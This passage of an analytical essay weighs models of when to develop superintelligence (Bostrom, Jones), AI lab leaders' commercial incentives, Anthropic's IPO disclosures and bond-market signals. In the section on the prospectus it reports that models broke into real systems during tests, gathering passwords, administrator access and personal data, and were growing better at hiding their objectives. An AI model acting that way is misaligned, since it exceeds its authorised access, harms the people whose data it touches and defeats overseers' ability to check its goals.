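The table assumes that delay does not harm future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drops that assumption in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them.

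Galaxies last for billions of years and a realistic delay lasts years or decades, so delay would lose only a tiny part of the time that extinction would lose. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a 1% chance of losing everything would be as bad as losing 10 million years. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

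This conclusion assumes that creating a happy person is as good as saving one, which many people reject. Bostrom also considered those who care only about people who already exist. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and would have much more reason to want speed.

### Jones's tradeoff between wealth and survival

Comparing lives with wealth is harder, and most of the abundance Altman describes is cheaper goods. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. According to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, he began the calculation out of curiosity as he watched developers such as Altman struggle with the dilemma.

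In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at rate *g* and brings a yearly extinction risk of *δ*. After *T* years,

consumption: *c* = *c*₀ · e^(*gT*)

chance of survival = e^(−*δT*)

Jones measures how well off people are with a utility function, in which death scores zero:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + log *c*, if *γ* = 1

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1−*γ*), if *γ* is any other number

The higher *γ* is, the faster extra consumption loses value. The constant *ū* determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones sets today's American consumption to 1 and chooses *ū* to match evidence on what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death. On that evidence, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

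Society should pick the *T* that makes survival times utility as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to keep running the AI until

*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) · *c*)

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from a little more consumption, so *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Today *v* is 6.

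Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. In the first year, people gain 10% more consumption and run a 1% risk of losing something worth six times their consumption, a cost of 6%. The gain is larger, so they continue. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10. If *γ* = 1, then *v* = 6 + log *c*, so log *c* has to reach 4:

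*c* = e⁴ ≈ 55

*T* = 4 / 0.10 = 40 years

chance of survival = e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 67%

The model calculates 40 years as the optimal period. Over that time, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 55 times as much consumption. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but a 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7, only slightly more than the original 6.

The answer is very different if *γ* = 2, which makes utility 7 − 1/*c*. Doubling today's consumption then raises utility from 6 to 6.5, doubling it again adds only 0.25, and even infinite wealth can't raise it above 7. People who are already fairly comfortable would therefore gain little from more wealth, but would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

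| *γ* | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterward | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the risk is 2% a year, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so society should never start, for every value of *γ* in the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

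He also notes that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, since extra consumption helps them more. But with *γ* = 2, the function implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead. That is absurd, so the model is a poor guide to how much risk people in the poorest countries should accept.

### Why longer lives change the answer

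In a second version, Jones supposes that using AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start and calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and people may also live twice as long.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
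|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For the higher values of *γ*, doubling the lifespan justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% death rate brings the total to 2%. Longer lives cut the death rate to 0.5% and the total to 1.5%. A benefit of one unit a year is then worth 1/0.015 ≈ 67 units instead of 1/0.02 = 50. Since 75% of 67 is about 50, people should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for the longer lives alone.

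With a much lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk in the last column rises above 90% for every *γ* in the table. This is because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever, so refusing it denies longer lives to every later generation. That comparison also explains the apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste*. If society could wait and get the same AI more safely, all those generations would still benefit.

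Jones acknowledges that waiting for safer AI might be best. Tom Houlden's forum post on Jones's paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), adds the option of a pause. Houlden corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and in the new version pausing is the best option in some cases.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what timing would be best for people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day without it.

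His first model offers a choice between launching now and never. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With an extinction risk of *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on assuming that AI would stop aging.

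His next model allows waiting while safety research lowers the risk. At 10% progress a year, for example, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year. The best delays include:

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk at first | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
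| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety progress is fast, because researchers soon finish the most useful work, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting later years generally favors delay. With a 3% annual discount rate, the best wait for a 50% risk and 1% safety progress rises from zero to 29 years. Doubling the assumed quality of life after AI shortens the waits.

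These delays are probably too short, even for people who accept Bostrom's values. He models 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people's remaining risk is concentrated in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. Using a 0.75% yearly death rate in the same formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk with 10% progress from 8 months to about 11 years. With 50% progress, it rises from 2.6 years to 4.4. The 11-year figure is slightly too high because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

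Bostrom's most useful refinement is to consider when to pause, since he expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years, and risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, after which progress is slow. Those 16 months cut the risk nearly in half, compared with about 6% at the earlier rate of 5% a year. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months, and if it is 50%, about 16 months.

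Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It resembles Amodei's reason for wanting an extra year or two now instead of in 2023, but it also recommends reaching AGI faster when possible. That part is risky because a company that hurries to AGI, planning to pause there, may find that competition prevents the pause. It would then miss both the safety work it skipped by hurrying and the work it planned to do during the pause. Bostrom recognizes that competition could limit a pause, and he lists ways a badly designed one could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers or to the military.

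### Objections to Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations and counts people's well-being instead of what they want. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

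Bostrom's own analysis strengthens this last point, because he says the best launch date differs from person to person. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with ten years left would gain on average at any extinction risk below 67%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. A single launch date would make some people take a bad bet.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a small chance of immortality. The objection is largely right, since even a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 70 years, which is more than 40.

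Bostrom replied there that he doesn't endorse the focus on existing people as a complete view, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. That is a fair reason to study it separately. But adding even a little concern for future people may lead to a quite different recommendation, since giving them a thousandth of the usual weight lowered the break-even threshold from 0.75 to 0.056 points.

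He also concedes that the best launch date could be much later if researchers found good anti-aging treatments without superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, though it matters a great deal. If the specialized medical AI that Suleyman wants to build could provide most of the cures, people wouldn't have to take the larger risk of building superintelligence to get them.

### What the models leave out

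Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people find the risk of extinction much worse. If 10% die, the survivors can rebuild and have children.

Jones's model also gives everyone the same consumption. Suppose instead that AI raises average consumption 55-fold but only doubles it for 99% of people. With *γ* = 1, their utility rises from 6 to 6.7, and a 67% chance of 6.7 is worth 4.5. The bet was slightly favorable when everyone got the average gain, but for these people it is now far worse than keeping the 6 they already have.

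Neither model includes a future in which humanity survives but lives badly. Someone could misuse an obedient AI to take permanent control of a country, and the new medicine might then keep both the ruler and the victims alive for centuries. If life under such a ruler were as bad as a good life is good, each percentage point of that risk would count twice as much as a point of extinction risk, because the victims would lose a good life and also have to live an equally bad one.

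Nobody knows the probabilities, either. In Jones's model, the best length of time to run AI falls from 40 years to zero when the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2%, and experts' guesses differ by far more than that. In Bostrom's, the best wait at a 50% risk rises from zero to 9.4 years when safety progress rises from 1% to 10% a year. People can use the models to find out which beliefs matter, but they have to supply those beliefs themselves.

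### When speed would be the right choice

For the abundance essays to justify going as fast as possible, several things would have to be true:

- A year of waiting buys little safety, less than about 0.75 percentage points on the simplest calculation.
- Future people count for almost nothing, or waiting doesn't make their existence any more likely.
- AI saves and lengthens lives, as well as making goods cheaper.
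- Those benefits reach most people, and safer kinds of AI couldn't provide them.
- A lasting tyranny or some other terrible outcome short of extinction is very unlikely.

Amodei's essay best meets the third condition, because it promises cures and a doubled lifespan, but he rejects the first. If two years of safety work cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the reduction would be more than three times the 1.5 points needed, even counting only people now alive. His claims about medicine are therefore consistent with asking for slower progress.

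Altman's case for speed needs more support. In his essays, he mostly promises cheap intelligence, energy and goods. Unless *γ* is close to 1, these benefits justify only a small extinction risk for people who are already comfortable. He also mentions cures, which would strengthen his case if they depended on superintelligence. But he wants to solve alignment before making superintelligence widely available, so he would have to show that going faster leaves enough time to do so.

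## How commercial interest could shape the claims

Anyone who uses Jones's or Bostrom's models has to estimate how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Many people will take these estimates from the heads of the labs, who know the technology well but also profit if others believe them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A financial interest that large doesn't make the leaders' claims false, but it is a good reason to check them.

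### Why it pays to say the prize is near

A lab has to commit money to chips, power and buildings long before it knows what its next models will earn. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal 11 or 12 years of revenue, and some of the contracts require minimum payments even if customers leave. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before its IPO and took in more than it spent in the first half of the year. But it can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing very fast, so its investors have to believe that it will.

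Investors care about when a payoff will arrive as well as how big it is. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that a lab will one day be worth $10 trillion, and wants a 15% yearly return for waiting. That chance is worth about $500 billion today if the payoff is five years away, but only about $120 billion if it is fifteen years away. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning an essay could raise a company's valuation just by persuading investors that superintelligence will come sooner.

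The same belief helps a lab in other ways. An engineer with several job offers may choose the company that seems about to make history, especially if it pays partly in shares. Businesses may buy AI tools early for fear of falling behind. Officials who expect superintelligence within a few years may approve datacenters faster.

Commercial interest could shape these claims without anyone lying. An executive who spends much of the day with investors and recruits, and whose wealth depends on whether superintelligence is near, may examine the arguments for short timelines less carefully than the arguments against them.

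### Why warnings can help too

Warnings about AI can help an AI company's business, because they suggest that its product is powerful and give customers a reason to pay for a careful supplier. When Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Quartz called it a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only lab worrying out loud. The Quartz writer allowed that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its Claude chatbot on the same day. The update is weak evidence, since AI companies update their products constantly, but the point about positioning is stronger. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, writes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers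 by emphasizing safety.

This explanation has limits, because a warning helps sell a product only if customers think the danger comes mainly from other suppliers or is too far off to affect them. An airline, for example, wouldn't attract passengers by announcing that its planes might crash.

Warnings can also lead to rules that favor large companies. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. If safety tests cost $50 million a year, a lab with Anthropic's revenue would spend less than 0.1 percent of that revenue on testing, while a rival with $50 million in revenue would have to close. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would apply only to models above a certain size, so most small companies would be exempt. The burden would fall on well-funded newcomers trying to reach the frontier, the rivals an established lab has most reason to fear.

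Some critics go further and say that talk of existential risk has caused much of the hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT brought in the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. This fits the order of events better, because people had warned about AI for years without attracting comparable investment.

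### The essays and the funding calendar

If the leaders wrote to raise money, their essays might cluster around the dates when their companies raised it.

| Essay | Nearest major financial event | Timing of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age*, September 23, 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, October 2, 2024 | 9 days before |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 11, 2024 | Amazon commits another $4 billion to Anthropic, November 22, 2024 | 42 days before |
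| *Reflections*, January 5, 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce the Stargate datacenter venture, January 21, 2025 | 16 days before |
| *Three Observations*, February 9, 2025 | Stargate, January 21, 2025 | 19 days after |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 10, 2025 | OpenAI raises $8.3 billion, August 1, 2025 | 52 days before |
| *Personal Superintelligence*, July 30, 2025 | Meta reports its quarterly results, July 30, 2025 | Same day |
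| *Abundant Intelligence*, September 23, 2025 | Nvidia and OpenAI announce their agreement, September 22, 2025 | 1 day after |
| *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, November 6, 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI revise their contract, October 28, 2025 | 9 days after |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 26, 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion, February 12, 2026 | 17 days before |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 10, 2026 | Anthropic sends regulators a draft prospectus, June 1, 2026 | 9 days after |
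| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus, October 26, 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks before |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026 | Anthropic prices its shares, November 18, 2026 | Same month |

At least nine of the twelve essays came within 30 days of a major financial event, but such events were so frequent that this is weaker evidence of commercial timing than it may appear. Besides the three OpenAI events in the table from October 2024 to August 2025 and the Nvidia agreement that September, a group led by SoftBank agreed on March 31, 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI.

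Five separate events fell between Altman's first and last posts in the table: the two completed fundraisings, Stargate, the SoftBank agreement and the Nvidia agreement. About two-thirds of the days in that period were within 30 days of at least one of these events. Four of Altman's five posts appeared on such days. Five dates chosen at random would include three or four such days on average, and at least four nearly half the time.

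Anthropic has raised money just as steadily. It sold shares at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that it raised a further $65 billion in late May, at a $965 billion valuation. Days later, it submitted its draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). Anything Amodei published that spring would have appeared close in time to one of these events.

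An essay's content is better evidence of commercial influence than its date. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The next day, Altman's *Abundant Intelligence* proposed building a gigawatt a week, promised to explain the financing later in the year, and said that more computing power was the key to more revenue. That post was plainly part of a business campaign. Suleyman's essay also came soon after a deal, but with good reason, because the revised contract had just freed Microsoft to pursue such AI on its own.

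A theory of hype should also predict something that could turn out false. If optimistic and frightening essays both count as marketing, no essay could be evidence against the theory. It could reasonably predict that a leader who needs more money will give ever earlier dates. Between October 2024 and January 2026, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI became about a year later, while his company's need for money grew enormously. But his wording also became more confident, so the test is far from decisive.

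### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is a useful comparison because, under American law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in one without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Shortly before the filing, The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the company would now have to discuss it in a document its officers and directors had signed.

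Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. According to Ortutay, 93 of its 335 pages are about risk. Mills counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in the one Meta filed for its initial public offering.

The length of Anthropic's risk disclosures is little evidence of what the company believes. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk but can seldom sue it for including a remote one, so lawyers list nearly everything. Optimistic forecasts carry more legal risk, because the special protection American law gives many company forecasts doesn't cover those in a first public share offering. A company therefore has good reason to warn broadly and avoid specific promises.

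| Subject | What Amodei has said elsewhere | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Prevention of most cancer, and a doubled lifespan, within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and other diseases |
| Catastrophe | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks" |
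| AI that builds better AI | Laws should set speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement | Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improvement, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Slowing down | The frontier labs should improve their models more slowly | Most of this has to happen across the industry, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The probability comes from *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), and the wording about cures comes from *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026).

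Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was much blunter in September, when he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If Anthropic's warnings were mainly meant to impress investors, it would probably not soften them in its prospectus.

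The passages on self-improvement are harder to reconcile with the essays. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. Amodei wants a law to stop AI from doing this without human intervention or understanding. The two positions are compatible if people stay involved in the research and the law restrains rivals too. But the prospectus gives investors a reason to expect Anthropic to automate AI development as far as the law allows.

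Some of the warnings describe events that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills writes, a model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more passwords and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which could make alignment harder to measure. It added that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. These disclosures support the essays' warnings better than forecasts do, because the company would face serious legal trouble if it had invented them.

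Anthropic also made optimistic claims to investors. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's belief that an "abundance of AI" will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. In his video for investors, Amodei said humanity could create "an age of miracles", but added that the company had to manage the risks carefully. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the company had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

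Demand was strong despite 93 pages of warnings. Investors may have found the warnings impressive or skipped them as legal boilerplate. Either way, warning people about AI seems to harm Anthropic less than one might expect, and warnings that do a company little harm are weaker evidence of its sincerity.

The law requires companies to disclose only risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. This would fill a gap, because Anthropic would have little reason to warn its shareholders about an AI that put a million people out of work and raised the company's profits.

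### What AGI was worth in a contract

For OpenAI and Microsoft, billions of dollars once depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, gave Microsoft rights only to technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would want a definition that was hard to meet.

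In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This definition depends on profit rather than capability, so a popular chatbot of modest intelligence could qualify.

Under the revised contract of October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports put at 20%, would end once the panel confirmed AGI. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, confirmation a year earlier would save it $10 billion. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, which removed most of OpenAI's remaining incentive to declare AGI early.

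This history is a reason to be cautious about Altman's statements on AGI from before October 2025. In June 2025, while the companies were renegotiating their contract, he wrote that the world already had "something close to AGI". He may well have believed it, but it was also useful to OpenAI for Microsoft to hear it. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, he said he wasn't reinterpreting the contract, which suggests he knew that a blog post could have legal consequences.

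### The critics' case

In *AI Generated Business*, a report published by the AI Now Institute in December 2024, technology and labor journalist Brian Merchant argues that the story of AGI helped OpenAI attract money and attention while it looked for a way to earn a profit. A machine that can do any job is the ideal product to promise, since every employer is a potential customer. The term "AGI" is also so vague that it is hard to say that a company has failed to deliver it.

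Anthropic's quarterly revenue has weakened part of this argument by showing that customers will pay a lot for AI that exists today. But companies can sell excellent coding tools for years without getting close to superintelligence, so the revenue doesn't support the claim that superintelligence is imminent.

In The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, Kate Aronoff says that Amodei, like every chief executive, wants to write his own rules. She doubts that his better ideas will become law while others in his industry spend heavily on politics. But Amodei wants the government to have the power to block his products, which a chief executive who only wanted freedom would be unlikely to request. Still, whoever drafts the rules has a lot of influence over which products they block, so Aronoff is right that lawmakers shouldn't leave the drafting to him.

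Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper public relations that would "provide cover for regulatory nihilism", as Goldman reported. The paper's proposals would require huge political changes, and he didn't expect those changes to happen without a serious campaign. A company can safely endorse a new tax system that nobody is about to pass while opposing a modest safety law that might pass.

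OpenAI's political activity lends some support to this charge. Its president, Greg Brockman, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the group had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. He also thought the paper improved on OpenAI's earlier ones, and liked its ideas on audits and incident reports. A company's political spending is better evidence of its priorities than its publications are, because campaigns cost much more than essays.

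Anthropic faces similar accusations. Critics in the forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* say the company presents itself as a supporter of strong oversight but lobbied against independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and whistleblower protection. If so, it acted more like a company that wants light rules for everybody than one that wants heavy rules to crush its competitors. Amodei openly favored light rules until 2026, so opposing strict ones wasn't hypocritical, though it undercuts an image as the industry's strictest lab.

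*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public promises about safety measures for more capable models, as the company became more valuable. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and the independent group SaferAI lowered the company's safety score from 2.2 to 1.9. The author says that every such step came at a higher valuation, but Anthropic's valuation has risen so steadily that the same is true of nearly everything it has done, including making stricter commitments. The weakening of the promises is more troubling than its timing, because the public can rely less on a promise that a company can rewrite.

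### Reasons to think they mean it

Several leaders held strong views about AI before they had much to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei notes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic. That work was about preventing accidents in machine-learning systems, so it is better evidence that he cares about safety than that superintelligence is near.

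The leaders' beliefs may have led them to start the companies, rather than their commercial interest shaping their beliefs. This answers the charge of dishonesty but leaves a selection bias. If a thousand equally informed people estimate when superintelligence will arrive, those with the earliest dates are the most likely to start an AI company. The founders' estimates will then be too early on average, even if all of them are sincere.

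Some actions have been expensive. Nolan writes that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, because this would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won in a district court in August, lost before a divided appeals panel in September, and has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned investors that the dispute could drive away customers whatever the outcome. Its valuation more than doubled within months of the ban, so the refusal may have done less financial harm than Amodei feared, though he couldn't have known that when he refused.

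The company's structure also makes it hard for outside shareholders to force it to abandon a costly safety policy. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and trustees with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, so the company still depends heavily on the judgment of people who own a lot of stock. In their letter to investors, the founders concede that managing AI's effects on society is "to some degree in tension" with a for-profit company's incentives.

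People with less to gain have reached similar conclusions about the dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement and he kept the shares. An Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, weeks before the share offering, and warned that the labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). These people mostly support the claims that powerful AI is near and dangerous, and lend much less support to the promise that it will make everyone rich.

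Amodei deserves credit for seeing this conflict in 2024, when he warned against "talking your book", but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. Two years later he was promising an age of miracles to prospective shareholders in his company.

### How much should an interested claim count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to adjust for a speaker's motives. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence is near. A lab's leader would say so 95% of the time if it were true and, because of the commercial benefits, 70% of the time if it were false. After hearing the claim, the reader should believe it with probability

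(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.775 ≈ 37%

The claim moves the reader by only seven points because the leader would probably have made it anyway. Other behavior would be much more informative:

| What the leader does | Chance if superintelligence is near | Chance if it isn't | Reader's belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is near, with a strong motive to say so | 95% | 70% | 37% |
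| Says it is near, with a weak motive | 95% | 30% | 58% |
| Gives up a very profitable product to prepare for it | 20% | 4% | 68% |
| Declines to say it is near, despite a strong motive | 5% | 30% | 7% |

An AI company leader who gave up their product would be acting against their commercial interest. Leaders would rarely do this even if superintelligence were near, but they would almost never do it otherwise, so it would be evidence that superintelligence is near. An announcement by Altman that superintelligence was decades away would also go against his interest, so it should change people's minds far more than another essay saying that it is close.

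A strong motive does not turn the claim into evidence against itself in any of these cases. Even if a leader would always say superintelligence is near, regardless of the truth, the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. Critics who show that a lab profits from a claim give readers a reason to ignore the leader's word, but they still have to answer the leader's arguments.

Agreement among leaders is weaker evidence than it seems, because they have similar incentives, read one another and hire from the same small group of researchers. If three of them made the claim independently, the reader's belief in it would rise to 52%. Given what they share, the right figure is probably closer to 37%.

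Amodei's calls for slower progress fall between ordinary promotion and a statement against interest. A slowdown would cost Anthropic money, but he wants its rivals to slow down too, which would help it keep its lead. Anthropic's self-imposed delays are better evidence of sincerity, though they are short. Amodei also says the company has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Outsiders could judge that claim more easily if he gave the amounts.

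### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think the industry benefits from talk of extinction because it draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such talk has this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

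In large, preregistered studies, people worried much more about immediate harms from AI than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms.

The result is about what individuals think after reading headlines. Legislatures have time for only so many hearings and foundations have limited budgets, so one subject can still displace another even if nobody's concern changes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding and regulators' attention, and cites other researchers who think that influential policy agendas have made present harms less visible. Settling the question would require studying how lawmakers and funders spend their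 time and money.

### What bond investors seem to think

Bond prices give some idea of what people expect when they have money at stake but don't work for an AI lab. In a standard model, the long-term interest rate after inflation is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth, and *γ* is the same number as in Jones's model, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. If *γ* is 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises interest rates by two points. An extra one-point chance of extinction each year raises them by one. As *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains, both abundance and extinction should therefore push rates up.

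Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, reported in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025) that yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Their *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) extended the study to 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that forecasters took as good news about the speed of AI progress.

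Taken literally, the formula implies that new models made investors expect slower growth or less danger. The economists drew that conclusion in an earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). A very small change in either belief, such as a drop of 0.05 points in expected yearly growth, would be enough to produce a fall of a tenth of a point. In the 2026 version, they say only that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

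*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that lower yields don't have to mean lower hopes for growth. For example, if AI made the economy grow faster, the government would collect more tax and could repay its debts more easily, so investors might lend to it at a lower rate. Yields might also fall because people save more for fear of losing their jobs to AI.

Investors in Anthropic have bet more directly on AI, but they could make a fortune without superintelligence if ordinary software did a large share of the world's office work.

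## How the predictions have fared

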